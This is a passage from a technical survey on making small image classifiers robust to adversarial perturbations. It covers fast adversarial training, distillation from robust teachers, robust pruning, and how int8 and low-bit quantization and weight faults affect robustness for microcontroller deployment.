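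None of the 60 FGSM combinations collapsed (20 at ε = 4/255 and 40 at 8/255). With Swin-B, accuracy under PGD-10 was on average 0.39 percentage points lower with FGSM than with PGD-7 at the smaller budget and 1.39 points lower at the larger one, while clean accuracy was 0.35 and 1.21 points higher. Under AutoAttack, the average losses on the dog and flower datasets were at most half a point. CIFAR-10 was the least favourable dataset for FGSM. When all weights were trained at 8/255, accuracy under PGD-10 was 57.6% with FGSM and 60.1% with PGD-7, but FGSM took 3.9 hours on one A100 GPU and PGD-7 took 13.8.

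Larger budgets caused collapses, starting at 12/255 when training all weights, 16/255 when training adapters and 24/255 when training bias terms. Training only the last layer stayed stable even at 32/255. The study suggests that freezing most of the weights protects the robust features learned in pretraining. At 8/255, neither a random start nor GradAlign improved robustness on Caltech256, and GradAlign took 51% longer.

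Freezing weights only partly reduces the time adversarial training takes, because the attack still has to backpropagate through the whole network to the input pixels. Training only the last layer of Swin-B on Caltech256 took 0.7 hours without attacks, 2.3 hours with FGSM and 12 hours with PGD-7.

How many weights to freeze depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, FGSM training of the last layer alone gave 32.5% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 57.6% for training all the weights. On Stanford Dogs, training the last layer alone did better, with 33.4% compared with 23.8%, probably because ImageNet already contains many dog breeds. Training the last layer first and then all the weights, with FGSM both times, raised accuracy on Stanford Dogs to 35.3% and took three hours. Using PGD-7 in both stages gave 36.6% but took 12.5 hours.

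These results are encouraging for fast training, but they come from very large models and short runs. The study's example of a collapse without pretraining was a ResNet-50, so the comparison changes the architecture as well as the starting point. Someone with a robust MobileNet could reasonably try plain FGSM first, checking it with PGD as in any single-step run.

### Distilling a robust teacher

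Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. If the teacher gives an image a 60% probability of being a cat and a 35% probability of being a dog, the student's training target reflects the image's ambiguity, which the label "cat" alone would not.

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, first tried distillation on clean images only, which avoids running attacks on the student. The results were unreliable. On CIFAR-10, a MobileNetV2 student with 2.3 million parameters reached 38.2% accuracy under PGD-20 with a ResNet-18 teacher that scored 44.5%, but only 21.7% with a wide ResNet teacher that scored 56.6%. A student on CIFAR-100 retained almost no robustness.

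Their method, ARD, therefore attacks the student during training:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha t^2 D\big(S_t(x+\delta),T_t(x)\big)+(1-\alpha)L\big(S_t(x),y\big)\Big].$$

S and T are the student's and teacher's probabilities, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The temperature t divides the scores before they become probabilities, which makes these more even. One update works as follows:

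1. Run PGD-10 on the student to find the change δ that most increases its ordinary classification loss.
2. Compute the teacher's output on the clean image.
3. Update the student so that its output on the attacked image moves towards the teacher's output on the clean one.

Goldblum and colleagues usually set α to 1, which removes the second loss term, so the true label is used only in the attack. With the wide ResNet teacher, the MobileNetV2 student reached 82.6% clean accuracy and 50.4% under PGD-20, compared with 80.5% and 46.9% with ordinary adversarial training.

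Distillation can help even when the teacher is no larger than the student. Distilling one ResNet-18 into another raised the student's accuracy under PGD-20 from 44.5% to 51.2%. At least part of the benefit must therefore come from training on the teacher's probabilities instead of hard labels.

RSLAD, which Zi and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the true labels altogether. Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025), in *ProARD*, write its two objectives as

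$$\begin{aligned}
\text{attack:}\quad & \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D\big(S(x+\delta),T(x)\big),\\
\text{training:}\quad & \min_\theta\ (1-\alpha)D\big(S(x),T(x)\big)+\alpha D\big(S(x+\delta),T(x)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The attack now perturbs the image to maximise the difference between the student's prediction and the teacher's prediction on the clean image. The training loss resembles that of TRADES, with the teacher's probabilities as the target for both the clean and the attacked image.

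### The strongest results for MobileNetV2

Most newer methods also run the teacher on attacked images. AdaAD, from 2023, searches for a single altered image on which the teacher's and student's outputs differ most. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CGARD, which searches for two images within the same perturbation limit. The first is hard for the student, and on the second the teacher must be at least as confident in the correct class as it is on the clean image. CGARD then trains the student so that its output on the hard image matches the teacher's outputs on both.

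The same group also developed CARD, a method that updates the teacher (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *CARD*). An already distilled student helps to fine-tune its teacher for 20 epochs, and the teacher then trains the student for another 30. SAAD, which Lee and Chung (2025) present in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, instead gives some training images more weight than others. A variant, SAAD-C, adds some training on clean images.

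The table shows MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. WRN stands for wide ResNet, followed by its depth and width.

| Training | Teacher | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | none | 79.99% | 45.11% |
| TRADES | none | 80.98% | 46.51% |
| RSLAD | WRN-34-10 | 83.11% | 50.28% |
| CGARD | WRN-34-10 | 82.19% | 50.86% |
| CARD | WRN-28-10 | 79.71% | 50.69% |
| SAAD | WRN-94-16 | 82.04% | 49.88% |
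| SAAD-C | WRN-94-16 | 85.16% | 49.34% |

Distillation helps a network of this size. RSLAD improved on TRADES by 3.8 points under AutoAttack and by 2.1 points on clean images. Progress since then has been slow. CGARD gained only another 0.6 points of robustness and lost 0.9 points of clean accuracy. In Lee and Chung's runs, RSLAD's robust accuracy on MobileNetV2 had a standard deviation of 0.6 points between seeds with one teacher, so a single run cannot establish a lead as small as CGARD's. On CIFAR-100, CGARD and CARD had the strongest results, both at 27.7%, compared with 26.9% for RSLAD and 23.3% for PGD training.

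Some of CARD's improvement comes from training for longer. In a test with MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100, the AdaAD student scored 25.55% under AutoAttack. Training the student for thirty more epochs with the unchanged teacher raised this to 26.15%, and fine-tuning the teacher first raised it to 26.40%. About 70% of the gain therefore needed no change to the teacher.

MobileNetV2 is a network for phones, with about 29 times as many parameters as ResNet-8. None of these studies tested a student small enough for a typical microcontroller.

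### A more robust teacher can be worse

Lee and Chung distilled 15 teachers from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, into a ResNet-18 using six methods. The most robust teacher was a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters and 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its students averaged 43.2%, below the 46.5% that ResNet-18 reached with TRADES and no teacher. The best students, averaging 51.9%, came from a WRN-34-10 with 46 million parameters and only 56.9% accuracy.

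Teacher size does not predict the results well, which counts against the explanation that a small student cannot imitate a very large teacher. Students of one teacher with 267 million parameters averaged 50.2%, while students of another with 36 million averaged 42.1%.

Lee and Chung point instead to how the teacher responds to attacks on the student. They count an attack as transferable if it leaves the teacher's output closer to its output under a direct attack than to its output on the clean image. In tests with RSLAD, attacks transferred for 98% of training images with the best teacher and 20% with the most robust one. When attacks do not transfer, the teacher remains almost certain of the correct class, so its probabilities are little better than hard labels. The student then overfits, and its robust accuracy declines late in training. Mixing true labels into a good teacher's outputs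 made the student more sensitive to the choice of training images, which supports this explanation.

SAAD weights each image by the entropy of the teacher's output on the student's adversarial example,

$$w=-\sum_c T_c(x+\delta)\log T_c(x+\delta).$$

If the teacher splits its probability 60% to 40% between two of ten classes, the image has a weight of 0.67. If it gives one class 99% and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, the weight is 0.08. Images on which the teacher is overconfident therefore contribute little to training.

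SAAD improves results with poor teachers, but part of the reported gain comes from weight averaging. With a ResNet-18 student and an unsuitable teacher, SAAD scored 50.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.8% for the strongest earlier method. Adding weight averaging to the earlier method raised its score to 48.2%, so averaging accounts for roughly three-fifths of the difference. With a suitable teacher, SAAD was ahead by only 0.1 points. A developer who can choose the teacher should try a moderately robust one first, and use SAAD if the teacher is fixed.

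### Can the student's examples be made in one step?

Fast adversarial training can be combined with distillation from a robust teacher, but in published results this greatly reduces robustness compared with ordinary adversarially robust distillation (ARD). Goldblum and colleagues' Fast-ARD combines ARD with Free adversarial training, which takes one attack step per update. With four replays of each batch, training took 5.2 hours instead of 41.1, and the MobileNetV2 student reached 83.5% clean accuracy. Its accuracy under PGD-20 was 37.1%, compared with 50.4% for ordinary ARD. Free training without a teacher reached only 23.1%.

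Those figures may understate how well single-step distillation can work. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiments, free training gave the wide ResNet far better robustness, so the schedule may have suited MobileNetV2 badly. Later single-step methods also use better starting points and penalties. However, CGARD, CARD and SAAD all take ten attack steps, so their results are not evidence about single-step training.

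RSLAD's attack objective suits a single-step attack better than the TRADES objective, which has zero gradient at the clean image. RSLAD compares the student with its teacher, so its gradient at the clean image is usually non-zero. A random start would still be sensible, because this gradient shrinks as the student comes to match the teacher.

Reducing the number of attack steps is a safer compromise. With four steps instead of ten, ARD reached 84.3% clean accuracy and 46.5% accuracy under PGD-20. Its robustness was close to that of ordinary ten-step adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 3.8 points higher. Goldblum and colleagues' timings imply about 3.6 hours per attack step, so the four-step run would take roughly 19.5 hours.

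For methods that attack teacher and student together, the teacher accounts for much of the time. Lee and Chung avoid most of this by approximating the teacher's score for the correct class with a straight line:

$$z_T^y(x+\delta)\approx z_T^y(x)+\nabla_x z_T^y(x)\cdot\delta.$$

One method backpropagates through the teacher once per image to find the slope, then takes ten attack steps through the student alone. Its attack is nearly four times as fast as AdaAD's, and the trained student is similarly robust.

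### Pruning with a robust criterion

Pruning sets most of a network's weights to zero. The simplest rule removes the smallest weights, but size is a poor guide to how much a weight helps under attack. Suppose a linear classifier has one input of 0.1 with weight 2 and another of 0.5 with weight 1. The inputs add 0.2 and 0.5 to the score for the correct class. An attacker who can change each input by 0.1 can reduce these contributions to 0 and 0.4, so it is better to keep the smaller weight, which the simplest rule would remove.

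*HYDRA*, a pruning method from 2020, chooses weights by their effect on the adversarial loss. For a trained network with weights θ, it looks for a mask m of zeros and ones that keeps at most k weights:

$$\min_{m}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta\odot m,x+\delta,y)\Big],\qquad \|m\|_0\le k.$$

There are far too many masks to try them all, so the method learns a score for each weight:

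1. Train the large network adversarially.
2. Freeze its weights. On each forward pass, use only the weights with the highest scores, and use the adversarial loss to update the scores.
3. Fix the selection and continue adversarial training on the weights that remain.

*HYDRA* (2020) compares this with removing the smallest weights from adversarially trained networks. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, on CIFAR-10. The robust figures come from an empirical attack other than AutoAttack.

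| Weights removed | VGG-16, smallest first | VGG-16, HYDRA | WRN-28-4, smallest first | WRN-28-4, HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 82.7 / 51.9% | 82.7 / 51.9% | 85.6 / 57.2% | 85.6 / 57.2% |
| 90% | 78.8 / 47.7% | 80.5 / 49.5% | 82.8 / 53.8% | 83.7 / 55.2% |
| 95% | 76.7 / 45.2% | 78.9 / 48.7% | 79.3 / 48.8% | 82.7 / 54.2% |
| 99% | 63.2 / 34.1% | 73.2 / 41.7% | 66.6 / 36.1% | 75.6 / 47.3% |

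The choice of which weights to keep matters more as fewer remain. The learned scores improved the wide ResNet's robust accuracy by 1.4 points with 90% of the weights pruned, and by 11.2 points with 99% pruned. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, they improved the same network's robust accuracy by 7.1 points at 99% pruning but lowered its clean accuracy by 0.6 points.

WRN-28-4 has roughly 5.8 million parameters, so pruning 99% of them leaves about 58,000, fewer than ResNet-8 has. The pruned network is still harder to deploy than ResNet-8, because a sparse network must also store the positions of its remaining weights, and its layers still produce activations of the original size. Goldblum and colleagues add that pruning leaves the depth unchanged, so inference may be no faster, and that it does not let the developer choose a different architecture. Distillation does allow that choice, so it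 is the more natural route when the device requires a particular architecture.

### Comparing the routes at equal size

Distillation has a smaller advantage over a well-tuned direct method. On ResNet-18, CGARD reached 52.5% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 4.4 points above a PGD-trained network without weight averaging in the same comparison. In the FastAT Benchmark, PGD with weight averaging reached 50.5% and the best single-step methods about 50%, which reduces CGARD's lead to between 2 and 2.5 points. The best student in Lee and Chung's comparison of teachers scored 53.5%, about a point above CGARD.

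For MobileNetV2, there is no equivalent AutoAttack result for a modern single-step method, so the gap of 4 to 6 points between distilled and directly trained networks probably overestimates what a teacher adds to a well-tuned run. The 14 points that a teacher added in the comparison with Free training probably overstate the benefit even more, because the baseline was very weak.

The table cannot rank pruning against distillation. HYDRA's unpruned WRN-28-4 already had higher robust accuracy than the much larger wide ResNet that Goldblum and colleagues used as a teacher, so the training or the attacks must have differed. The table does support pruning weights by learned scores rather than by size. Fine-tuned transformers are too large for an equal-size comparison.

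### What a teacher costs for one student and for ten

Goldblum and colleagues timed their MobileNetV2 runs on a single consumer GPU but give no time for training the teacher. A rough estimate is 45.2 hours, the time Zhang and colleagues' PGD-10 run took on a wide ResNet. Free training should take about as long as Fast-ARD, since both make one pass per update. The hours for ten students are averages per student.

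| Route | One student | Ten students, each | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free training, no teacher | 5.2 h | 5.2 h | 23.1% |
| Fast-ARD | 50.4 h | 9.7 h | 37.1% |
| PGD-10, no teacher | 41.1 h | 41.1 h | 46.9% |
| ARD | 86.3 h | 45.6 h | 50.4% |

Training a teacher improves robustness by 3.5 points. Compared with PGD-10, it roughly doubles the training time for one student but adds only 11% when ten students share the teacher. With Fast-ARD, the teacher takes up most of the total training time for one student and almost half for ten.

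These hours depend heavily on the hardware. The wide ResNet needs about 71 times as many multiply-accumulates per image as MobileNetV2, but MobileNetV2 uses a GPU inefficiently. If training time were proportional to arithmetic, training the teacher for 105 epochs would take as long as training 37 students for 200 epochs each. If ten students shared the teacher, each student's share of the teacher's training time would still be 3.7 times its own training time.

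Using a teacher that trains faster affects total training time more than using a student that trains faster. The ResNet-18 teacher produced a MobileNetV2 student with 50.2% accuracy under PGD-20, almost the same as with the wide ResNet, though clean accuracy was 3.2 points lower. Averaged PGD training of a ResNet-18 took just under two hours in the FastAT Benchmark, which would add about 5% to the time for one ARD run. Downloading a robust teacher avoids this extra time, provided the teacher proves suitable.

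Several students can also share the teacher's outputs in ARD and RSLAD, which run the teacher only on unattacked images. With the usual random shifts of up to four pixels and mirroring, each CIFAR-10 image has 162 versions, and storing ten probabilities for every version of all 50,000 images takes 324 MB. AdaAD, CGARD and SAAD run the teacher on each student's own adversarial examples, so students cannot share stored outputs in these methods.

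Pruning benefits less from sharing one large network across several versions. The large network is trained only once, but each new sparsity level requires repeating the weight selection and retraining on it, and zeroed weights do not normally speed up training on a GPU. If the large network took 45 hours to train, and selection and retraining together took another 45, one pruned version would take about 90 hours and ten would average about 50 hours each.

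ProARD, by Mousavi and colleagues, trains many students together instead of one at a time. It adversarially trains one large network for 300 epochs, then distils it for another 360 into smaller networks that share its weights. The distillation first reduces the networks' width or filter size, then their depth, and finally the inner size of their blocks. A predictor trained on 2,000 of these networks estimates clean and robust accuracy, so a search can pick one for each device without retraining. On CIFAR-10, the selected MobileNet-type network had 5.3 million parameters and reached 80.6% clean accuracy and 50.9% under PGD-20. A separately distilled MobileNetV3 with 4.2 million parameters reached 81.2% and 50.5%.

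ProARD reports a 60-fold saving in GPU hours for 50 devices. The whole ProARD run would then take less GPU time than a single RSLAD run, which is hard to believe unless the comparison trains a new teacher for every device. With a shared teacher the saving would be smaller, though one ProARD run for 50 devices should still take far less GPU time than 50 RSLAD runs. The search also limits the amount of arithmetic but not the number of parameters, and the selected network had more parameters than the one it was compared with.

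## Quantizing and pruning a robust network

A microcontroller usually runs an int8 copy of the trained network, sometimes with many weights removed. Either change slightly alters the function the network computes, so robustness measured on the original may not carry over to the copy.

### How int8 rounding works

An 8-bit integer has 256 possible values, from −128 to 127. To map real numbers onto them, a quantizer uses a scale s, which is the distance between neighbouring values, and a zero point z, which is the integer that represents zero:

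$$q = \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{round}(x/s) + z,\ -128,\ 127\big), \qquad \hat{x} = s\,(q - z).$$

Suppose a layer's outputs range from −1 to 4.1. The scale is then 5.1/255 = 0.02 and the zero point is −78, so −1 becomes −128 and 4.1 becomes 127. An output of 1.337 is 66.85 steps above zero. This rounds to 67, and the device stores 67 − 78 = −11. Converting back gives 0.02 × 67 = 1.34, an error of 0.003. The error for any value inside the range is at most half a step, here 0.01, but the device clips values outside the range, so their error can be larger.

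For image inputs between 0 and 1, the natural quantization scale is 1/255, with a zero point of −128. The pixel values of an ordinary camera image fall exactly on these steps, and the usual attack budget of ε = 8/255 spans eight of them. Rounding moves an input value by at most half a step, which is a sixteenth of that budget, so it cannot remove the attack.

Rounding the weights adds an error of its own. Song, Fallon and Li (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, separate the two effects for a single layer. If an attack changes the input x by Δx and quantization changes the weights W by ΔW, the layer's output changes by

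$$(W+\Delta W)(x+\Delta x) - Wx = \underbrace{W\Delta x}_{\text{attack}} + \underbrace{\Delta W x}_{\text{rounding}} + \Delta W \Delta x .$$

The last term is usually small. A linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and input (0.6, 0.4, 0.8) illustrates the other two. An attack with ε = 0.1 shifts its score by 0.35. If the largest weight sets the scale, int8 rounding moves each weight by at most 0.008 and the score by at most 0.014. With 3-bit weights, stored as whole numbers from −3 to 3, rounding can move a weight by 0.33 and the score by up to 0.6. Rounding to 8 bits therefore has a negligible effect compared with the attack, but rounding to 3 bits can shift the score more than the attack does.

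### Quantizing after training or during it

Post-training quantization starts from a trained network and does not train its weights further. The developer runs some sample images through the network to find the range of values in each layer, calculates the scales and zero points from those ranges, and rounds the values.

Quantization-aware training simulates rounding while the network trains. Each forward pass uses rounded weights and activations, but the updates go to a full-precision copy of the weights. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation would normally pass no gradient through it. The usual solution, the straight-through estimator, treats the slope as 1. The network can then adapt to the rounding, which helps if post-training quantization lowers accuracy too much. Song and colleagues cite earlier evidence that it sometimes does so even at eight bits, especially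 in small models.

For a robust network, the extra training is also a risk, because weights that keep learning can lose their robustness.

### Undefended microcontroller networks in int8

The most direct evidence on microcontroller networks comes from Costa and Pinto. They tested a ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10 and two small convolutional networks, one on Visual Wake Words (detecting whether a person is in view) and one on photographs of coffee plants with four classes of disease. After training, they quantized all three to int16 and int8 in the format of TensorFlow Lite Micro, a common runtime for microcontrollers.

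Costa and Pinto used ten attacks. Six need gradients, including PGD and AutoAttack, two use only the output scores, and two use only the final answer. They tuned the attacks to push the floating-point networks below chance accuracy, then used the same settings on the quantized ones. The gradient-based attacks could not run directly on the integer networks, so they computed the perturbed images on the floating-point version and transferred them.

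Rounding seemed to stop some of these attacks. The table shows five of them against the undefended ResNet-8. Dividing the total reported change by the 3,072 values in an image gives the average change per value, in levels out of 255. C&W (Carlini and Wagner) has versions that minimise different measures of change.

| Attack | Average change, in levels | Floating-point accuracy | Int16 accuracy | Int8 accuracy |
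|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.16 | 0.0% | 36.7% | 68.7% |
| C&W, smallest distance | 0.24 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 75.7% |
| DeepFool | 0.27 | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| AutoAttack | 0.78 | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| C&W, smallest maximum change | 1.11 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |

The first three attacks make changes that are mostly smaller than half a level, and int8 rounds these away. Int16 rounding is much finer, so its effect on the same attacks probably has another cause. These attacks stop just past the decision boundary, and even a tiny shift in the boundary can put an image back on the correct side. Neither effect protects the network against a slightly larger perturbation. AutoAttack left the int8 network with 9.8% accuracy on a budget of only 0.004, about one level.

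Costa and Pinto conclude that inputs lie further from the decision boundary in int8 networks, but the AutoAttack result contradicts this. Part of their evidence comes from the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's answers to search for the closest adversarial example. On CIFAR-10, the average straight-line distance it found rose from 0.19 in floating point to 1.38 in int8. However, AutoAttack fooled the int8 network on most images by changing each of the 3,072 values by at most 0.004, which amounts to a distance of no more than 0.22. The Boundary Attack had failed to find these nearer examples.

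Square Attack, the random search that is also part of AutoAttack, was similarly weak when run directly on the int8 ResNet-8. With a cap on the change to each value, it left the network at 82.3% accuracy. Examples that the same attack found on the floating-point network reduced the int8 network's accuracy to 29.9%. Costa and Pinto attribute this to gradient masking. Small changes to the input often leave an integer network's output the same, so an attack gets no information about which changes help. When they estimated gradients by making small changes to the input, 88% of the entries were zero in int8, compared with 70% in floating point.

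### Which defences survived quantization

Costa and Pinto then tested six defences. Four act during training: PGD adversarial training, a variant called Sinkhorn adversarial training, ensemble adversarial training, and defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened outputs. The other two clean the input before classification. For PGD training they used ten steps and ε = 0.008, which is about two pixel levels and a quarter of the usual budget.

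Even this small budget reduced clean accuracy from 88.3% to 82.2% on CIFAR-10, from 91.3% to 78.7% on Visual Wake Words, and from 97.0% to 95.9% on the coffee images. Quantizing the PGD-trained networks to int8 changed their clean accuracy by at most 0.4 points, leaving CIFAR-10 at 81.8%. The undefended CIFAR-10 network lost 0.8 points in the same conversion, so there is no sign that adversarial training made the network more sensitive to int8 rounding.

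The next table gives the int8 networks' clean accuracy and their accuracy on AutoAttack examples transferred from the floating-point networks. The perturbation budget was 0.004, except for the coffee images, where it was 0.009.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Visual Wake Words | Coffee plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5 / 9.8% | 91.0 / 2.2% | 97.0 / 9.5% |
| PGD | 81.8 / 73.2% | 78.5 / 81.4% | 96.0 / 76.9% |
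| Defensive distillation | 82.6 / 65.7% | 82.9 / 69.7% | 95.0 / 91.8% |
| Ensemble | 85.6 / 8.2% | 74.8 / 2.3% | 97.4 / 10.4% |

PGD training clearly helped, and quantization did not undo the improvement. In floating point, the PGD-trained ResNet-8 had 69.3% accuracy under the same attack. On Visual Wake Words, accuracy under attack is higher than clean accuracy, which suggests that the attacks ran on a smaller sample of images. Differences of a few points in this table therefore mean little.

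Defensive distillation also looks good here, but probably because it hides useful gradients and scores from AutoAttack without moving the decision boundary much. DeepFool had to move images an average distance of 0.08 to change the undefended CIFAR-10 network's answer, 0.09 after distillation and 0.42 after PGD training. The Boundary Attack needed no greater distance on the distilled network than on the undefended one.

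Costa and Pinto count a defence as successful if accuracy under attack stays within 20 points of the undefended network's clean accuracy. By this measure, every training-based defence that worked in floating point also worked after quantization. Some weak defences failed in floating point but looked successful in int8 because of masking.

A pass-or-fail threshold can hide large changes. Under a version of Square Attack that limits straight-line distance, the PGD-trained ResNet-8 fell from 63.5% in floating point to 54.0% in int8 and 44.5% in int16. It had already missed the threshold in floating point, so this does not count against the rule. The attack also made larger perturbations on the quantized networks, so rounding may not explain the whole drop.

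Transferred attacks still worked against the defended networks. When computed on the PGD-trained floating-point networks, the C&W attack that minimises the maximum change cut int8 accuracy to 18.0% on CIFAR-10, 42.6% on Visual Wake Words and 29.5% on the coffee images. Its perturbations reached about five levels, more than twice the training budget, so training for robustness to two levels gave limited protection against larger changes.

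The two input filters are harder to judge. Feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colour levels and smooths the image, raised int8 accuracy on the AutoAttack examples to 70.6% on CIFAR-10 and 95.3% on Visual Wake Words, but only to 14.4% on the coffee images. Costa and Pinto reused examples made against the unfiltered networks, whereas a real attacker could take the filter into account. Feature squeezing also needs a microcontroller with signal-processing or floating-point hardware. The other filter, Pixel Defend, is too large for these devices because its generative network has more than two million parameters. It also sometimes protected the quantized networks less well. Against GeoDA, an attack that has access only to the network's final answer, it kept CIFAR-10 accuracy at 78.8% in floating point but only 37.5% in int8, where the attack also made larger changes to the images.

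All the int8 results are upper limits on true robustness. TensorFlow Lite Micro uses different number formats within a layer, so gradients cannot be calculated exactly on the integer network. A better attack might therefore find more errors, and attacks designed for quantized devices try to do so. The study also provides little evidence about robustness at the usual budget of 8/255, because its AutoAttack perturbations on CIFAR-10 and Visual Wake Words were only about an eighth of that size.

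### Fast-trained networks in int8

Ensemble adversarial training is the closest of these defences to a fast method. It adds adversarial examples to the training set that were made on other networks with FGSM, a one-step attack. In Costa and Pinto's tests, it gave almost no protection against AutoAttack, even without quantization. The floating-point ResNet-8 trained this way had only 5.3% accuracy under that attack. Costa and Pinto suspect that stronger training attacks would have helped.

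The other robust networks discussed below all came from PGD training. None of these studies tested a network trained with a modern single-step method, such as N-FGSM or LIET, in int8. If a fast-trained network is robust in floating point, there is no obvious reason why int8 should affect it differently from a PGD-trained one. Collapsed networks may be an exception, because Zhao and colleagues found that they contain outlier weights, and a single very large weight can increase the scale and make the rounding coarser for all the others. A developer should therefore compare the floating-point and int8 versions instead of assuming that the PGD results apply.

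### Why three-bit weights gave the opposite result

Song and colleagues concluded that adversarially trained networks are so vulnerable to quantization that adversarial training cannot be used directly for quantized models. They rounded weights to three bits and left activations in floating point. On MNIST, this reduced the clean accuracy of a four-layer network trained with PGD from 98.4% to 42.7%, and its accuracy under PGD attack from 97.8% to 33.8%. A network trained normally lost only 0.2 percentage points of clean accuracy.

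On CIFAR-10, quantizing the PGD-trained wide ResNet to three bits reduced its clean accuracy from 87.3% to 19.8% and its accuracy under PGD from 66.8% to 17.9%. The ordinary network's clean accuracy also fell, from 95.0% to 47.9%, so adversarial training was not the only cause. A third version, retrained on examples generated to widen the margin around its decision boundary, kept 90.1% clean accuracy, so three bits can be enough for this architecture, depending on how it was trained.

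To explain the difference, Song and colleagues measured how strongly each layer's rounding error ΔW could amplify the layer's input, using the largest singular value of ΔW. In the last layer of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this value was above 2, so the resulting error in the layer's output could be more than twice as large as its input.

Bit width explains most of the disagreement with Costa and Pinto. If the largest weight sets the scale, a step in a 3-bit format is about 42 times as large as in int8. Li, Meng and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest test of intermediate widths in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*. They quantized a PGD-trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with PGD at the usual ε = 8/255. The network has about 270,000 parameters, which is in the range of microcontroller models. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then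 accuracy under PGD. All four rows start from robust weights.

| Method | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization after training | 77.1 / 46.4% | 77.0 / 46.6% | 76.2 / 47.8% |
| Quantization-aware training on clean images | 90.9 / 0.0% | 90.5 / 0.0% | 89.0 / 0.1% |
| Quantization-aware training on PGD examples | 77.5 / 46.3% | 77.4 / 47.4% | 76.2 / 48.5% |
| Distillation from a robust network | 76.7 / 47.9% | 76.7 / 48.2% | 74.4 / 45.1% |

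The first row supports Costa and Pinto's finding at a realistic budget. Quantizing to eight bits after training lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points and did not reduce robustness. Quantizing to four bits did little harm, but at two bits the network did not work at all. Li and colleagues' robustness figures rise slightly as bit width falls, from 46.4% to 47.8%, although they write that robustness falls with bit width in this setting. A rise this small could be chance, or PGD may be slightly less effective against a more coarsely rounded network.

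The rounding method matters too. Li and colleagues used a quantizer that places more levels where values are common, while Song and colleagues spaced theirs evenly. The architectures also differed, so these results do not show that robustness always disappears between four bits and three. Still, int8 was comfortably precise enough to preserve robustness in both Li and colleagues' and Costa and Pinto's experiments.

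Li and colleagues also explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether fewer bits help or hurt. Ordinary networks can gain apparent robustness to very small perturbations as precision falls. At ε = 1/255, reducing one network's activations to two bits raised its accuracy under PGD-20 by 33 points, and reducing its weights to two bits raised it by seven. At 8/255, ordinary networks had essentially no robustness at any precision. Studies that test small perturbations on ordinary networks can therefore reach the opposite conclusion from studies that test large perturbations on robust networks.

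### Clean fine-tuning removes robustness

Quantization-aware training on clean images (second row of the table) removed essentially all of the network's robustness and raised clean accuracy to about 90%. The same happened at 32 bits, so the clean images caused the loss, not the rounding. This is the most important practical warning, because a developer who watched only clean accuracy would see a 13-point improvement in the int8 network and miss the loss of robustness.

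Using PGD examples during quantization-aware training prevents this, but brings back the extra computation of running the attack. Starting from robust weights is also important. Adversarial quantization-aware training that started from an ordinary network reached only 67.2% clean accuracy and 36.9% under PGD at eight bits. Song and colleagues also tried combining adversarial and quantization-aware training and found it worse than adversarial training alone, though they give no figures. A single-step attack would take less computation than PGD, but neither study tested one.

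Distillation makes it possible to quantize a robust network without generating attacks. The quantized network starts from robust weights and learns to match a robust full-precision network. With 1% of the dataset, the eight-bit network reached 77.9% clean accuracy and 45.7% under PGD, while the four-bit network reached only 66.9% and 43.4%. Goldblum and colleagues found clean distillation unreliable. It may have worked better here because the quantized network started from robust weights.

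### Pruned networks and faulty weights

A weight can also change after deployment, for example if a memory cell fails and permanently holds the value zero. This removes the whole weight, which is a much larger error than int8 rounding, where a weight changes by at most 0.4% of the largest weight if that weight sets the scale.

In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) simulated such faults in an MNIST network with three convolutional layers. They first trained it on clean images, then for five more epochs on clean and PGD-40 images together, with ε = 0.3. To prune it, they removed the smallest weights and retrained. The network stayed in floating point throughout.

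Pruning alone did little damage. Removing 80% of the network's weights lowered its clean accuracy from 98.4% to 98.3% and its accuracy under PGD from 91.2% to 89.6%. However, MNIST is an easy task, and removing the smallest weights did more harm in the CIFAR-10 experiments with *HYDRA*.

Faults harmed the adversarially trained network more than they harmed an ordinary one, and the difference became clear when more than 20% of the weights were stuck at zero. Song and colleagues similarly found on MNIST that large rounding errors hurt the robust network far more. Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that adversarial training produces a carefully placed decision boundary, which weight errors push back towards the data, but they stress that their experiment does not prove this.

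Pruned networks were not consistently more sensitive to faults. With 40% of the remaining weights stuck at zero, accuracy under PGD was 60.5% for the unpruned network, 81.1% for the one with 40% of its weights pruned, and 54.8% for the one with 80% pruned. The unpruned network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 29.5 points across five runs, so this ranking may not be real. With 80% of the remaining weights stuck at zero, every version's accuracy was close to chance.

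These fault rates are extreme for a microcontroller's flash memory. They are more relevant to experimental chips that store weights in analogue memory cells, although the simulation leaves out analogue noise and cells stuck at nonzero values.

Combining pruning with int8 can make a network much smaller. ResNet-8 takes about 79 KB at one byte per weight. Pruning 80% of the weights leaves 16 KB of values, and recording which weights remain takes another 10 KB, at one bit per original weight. The total is 26 KB, provided the software on the device can read this format.

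### Compression is not a defence by itself

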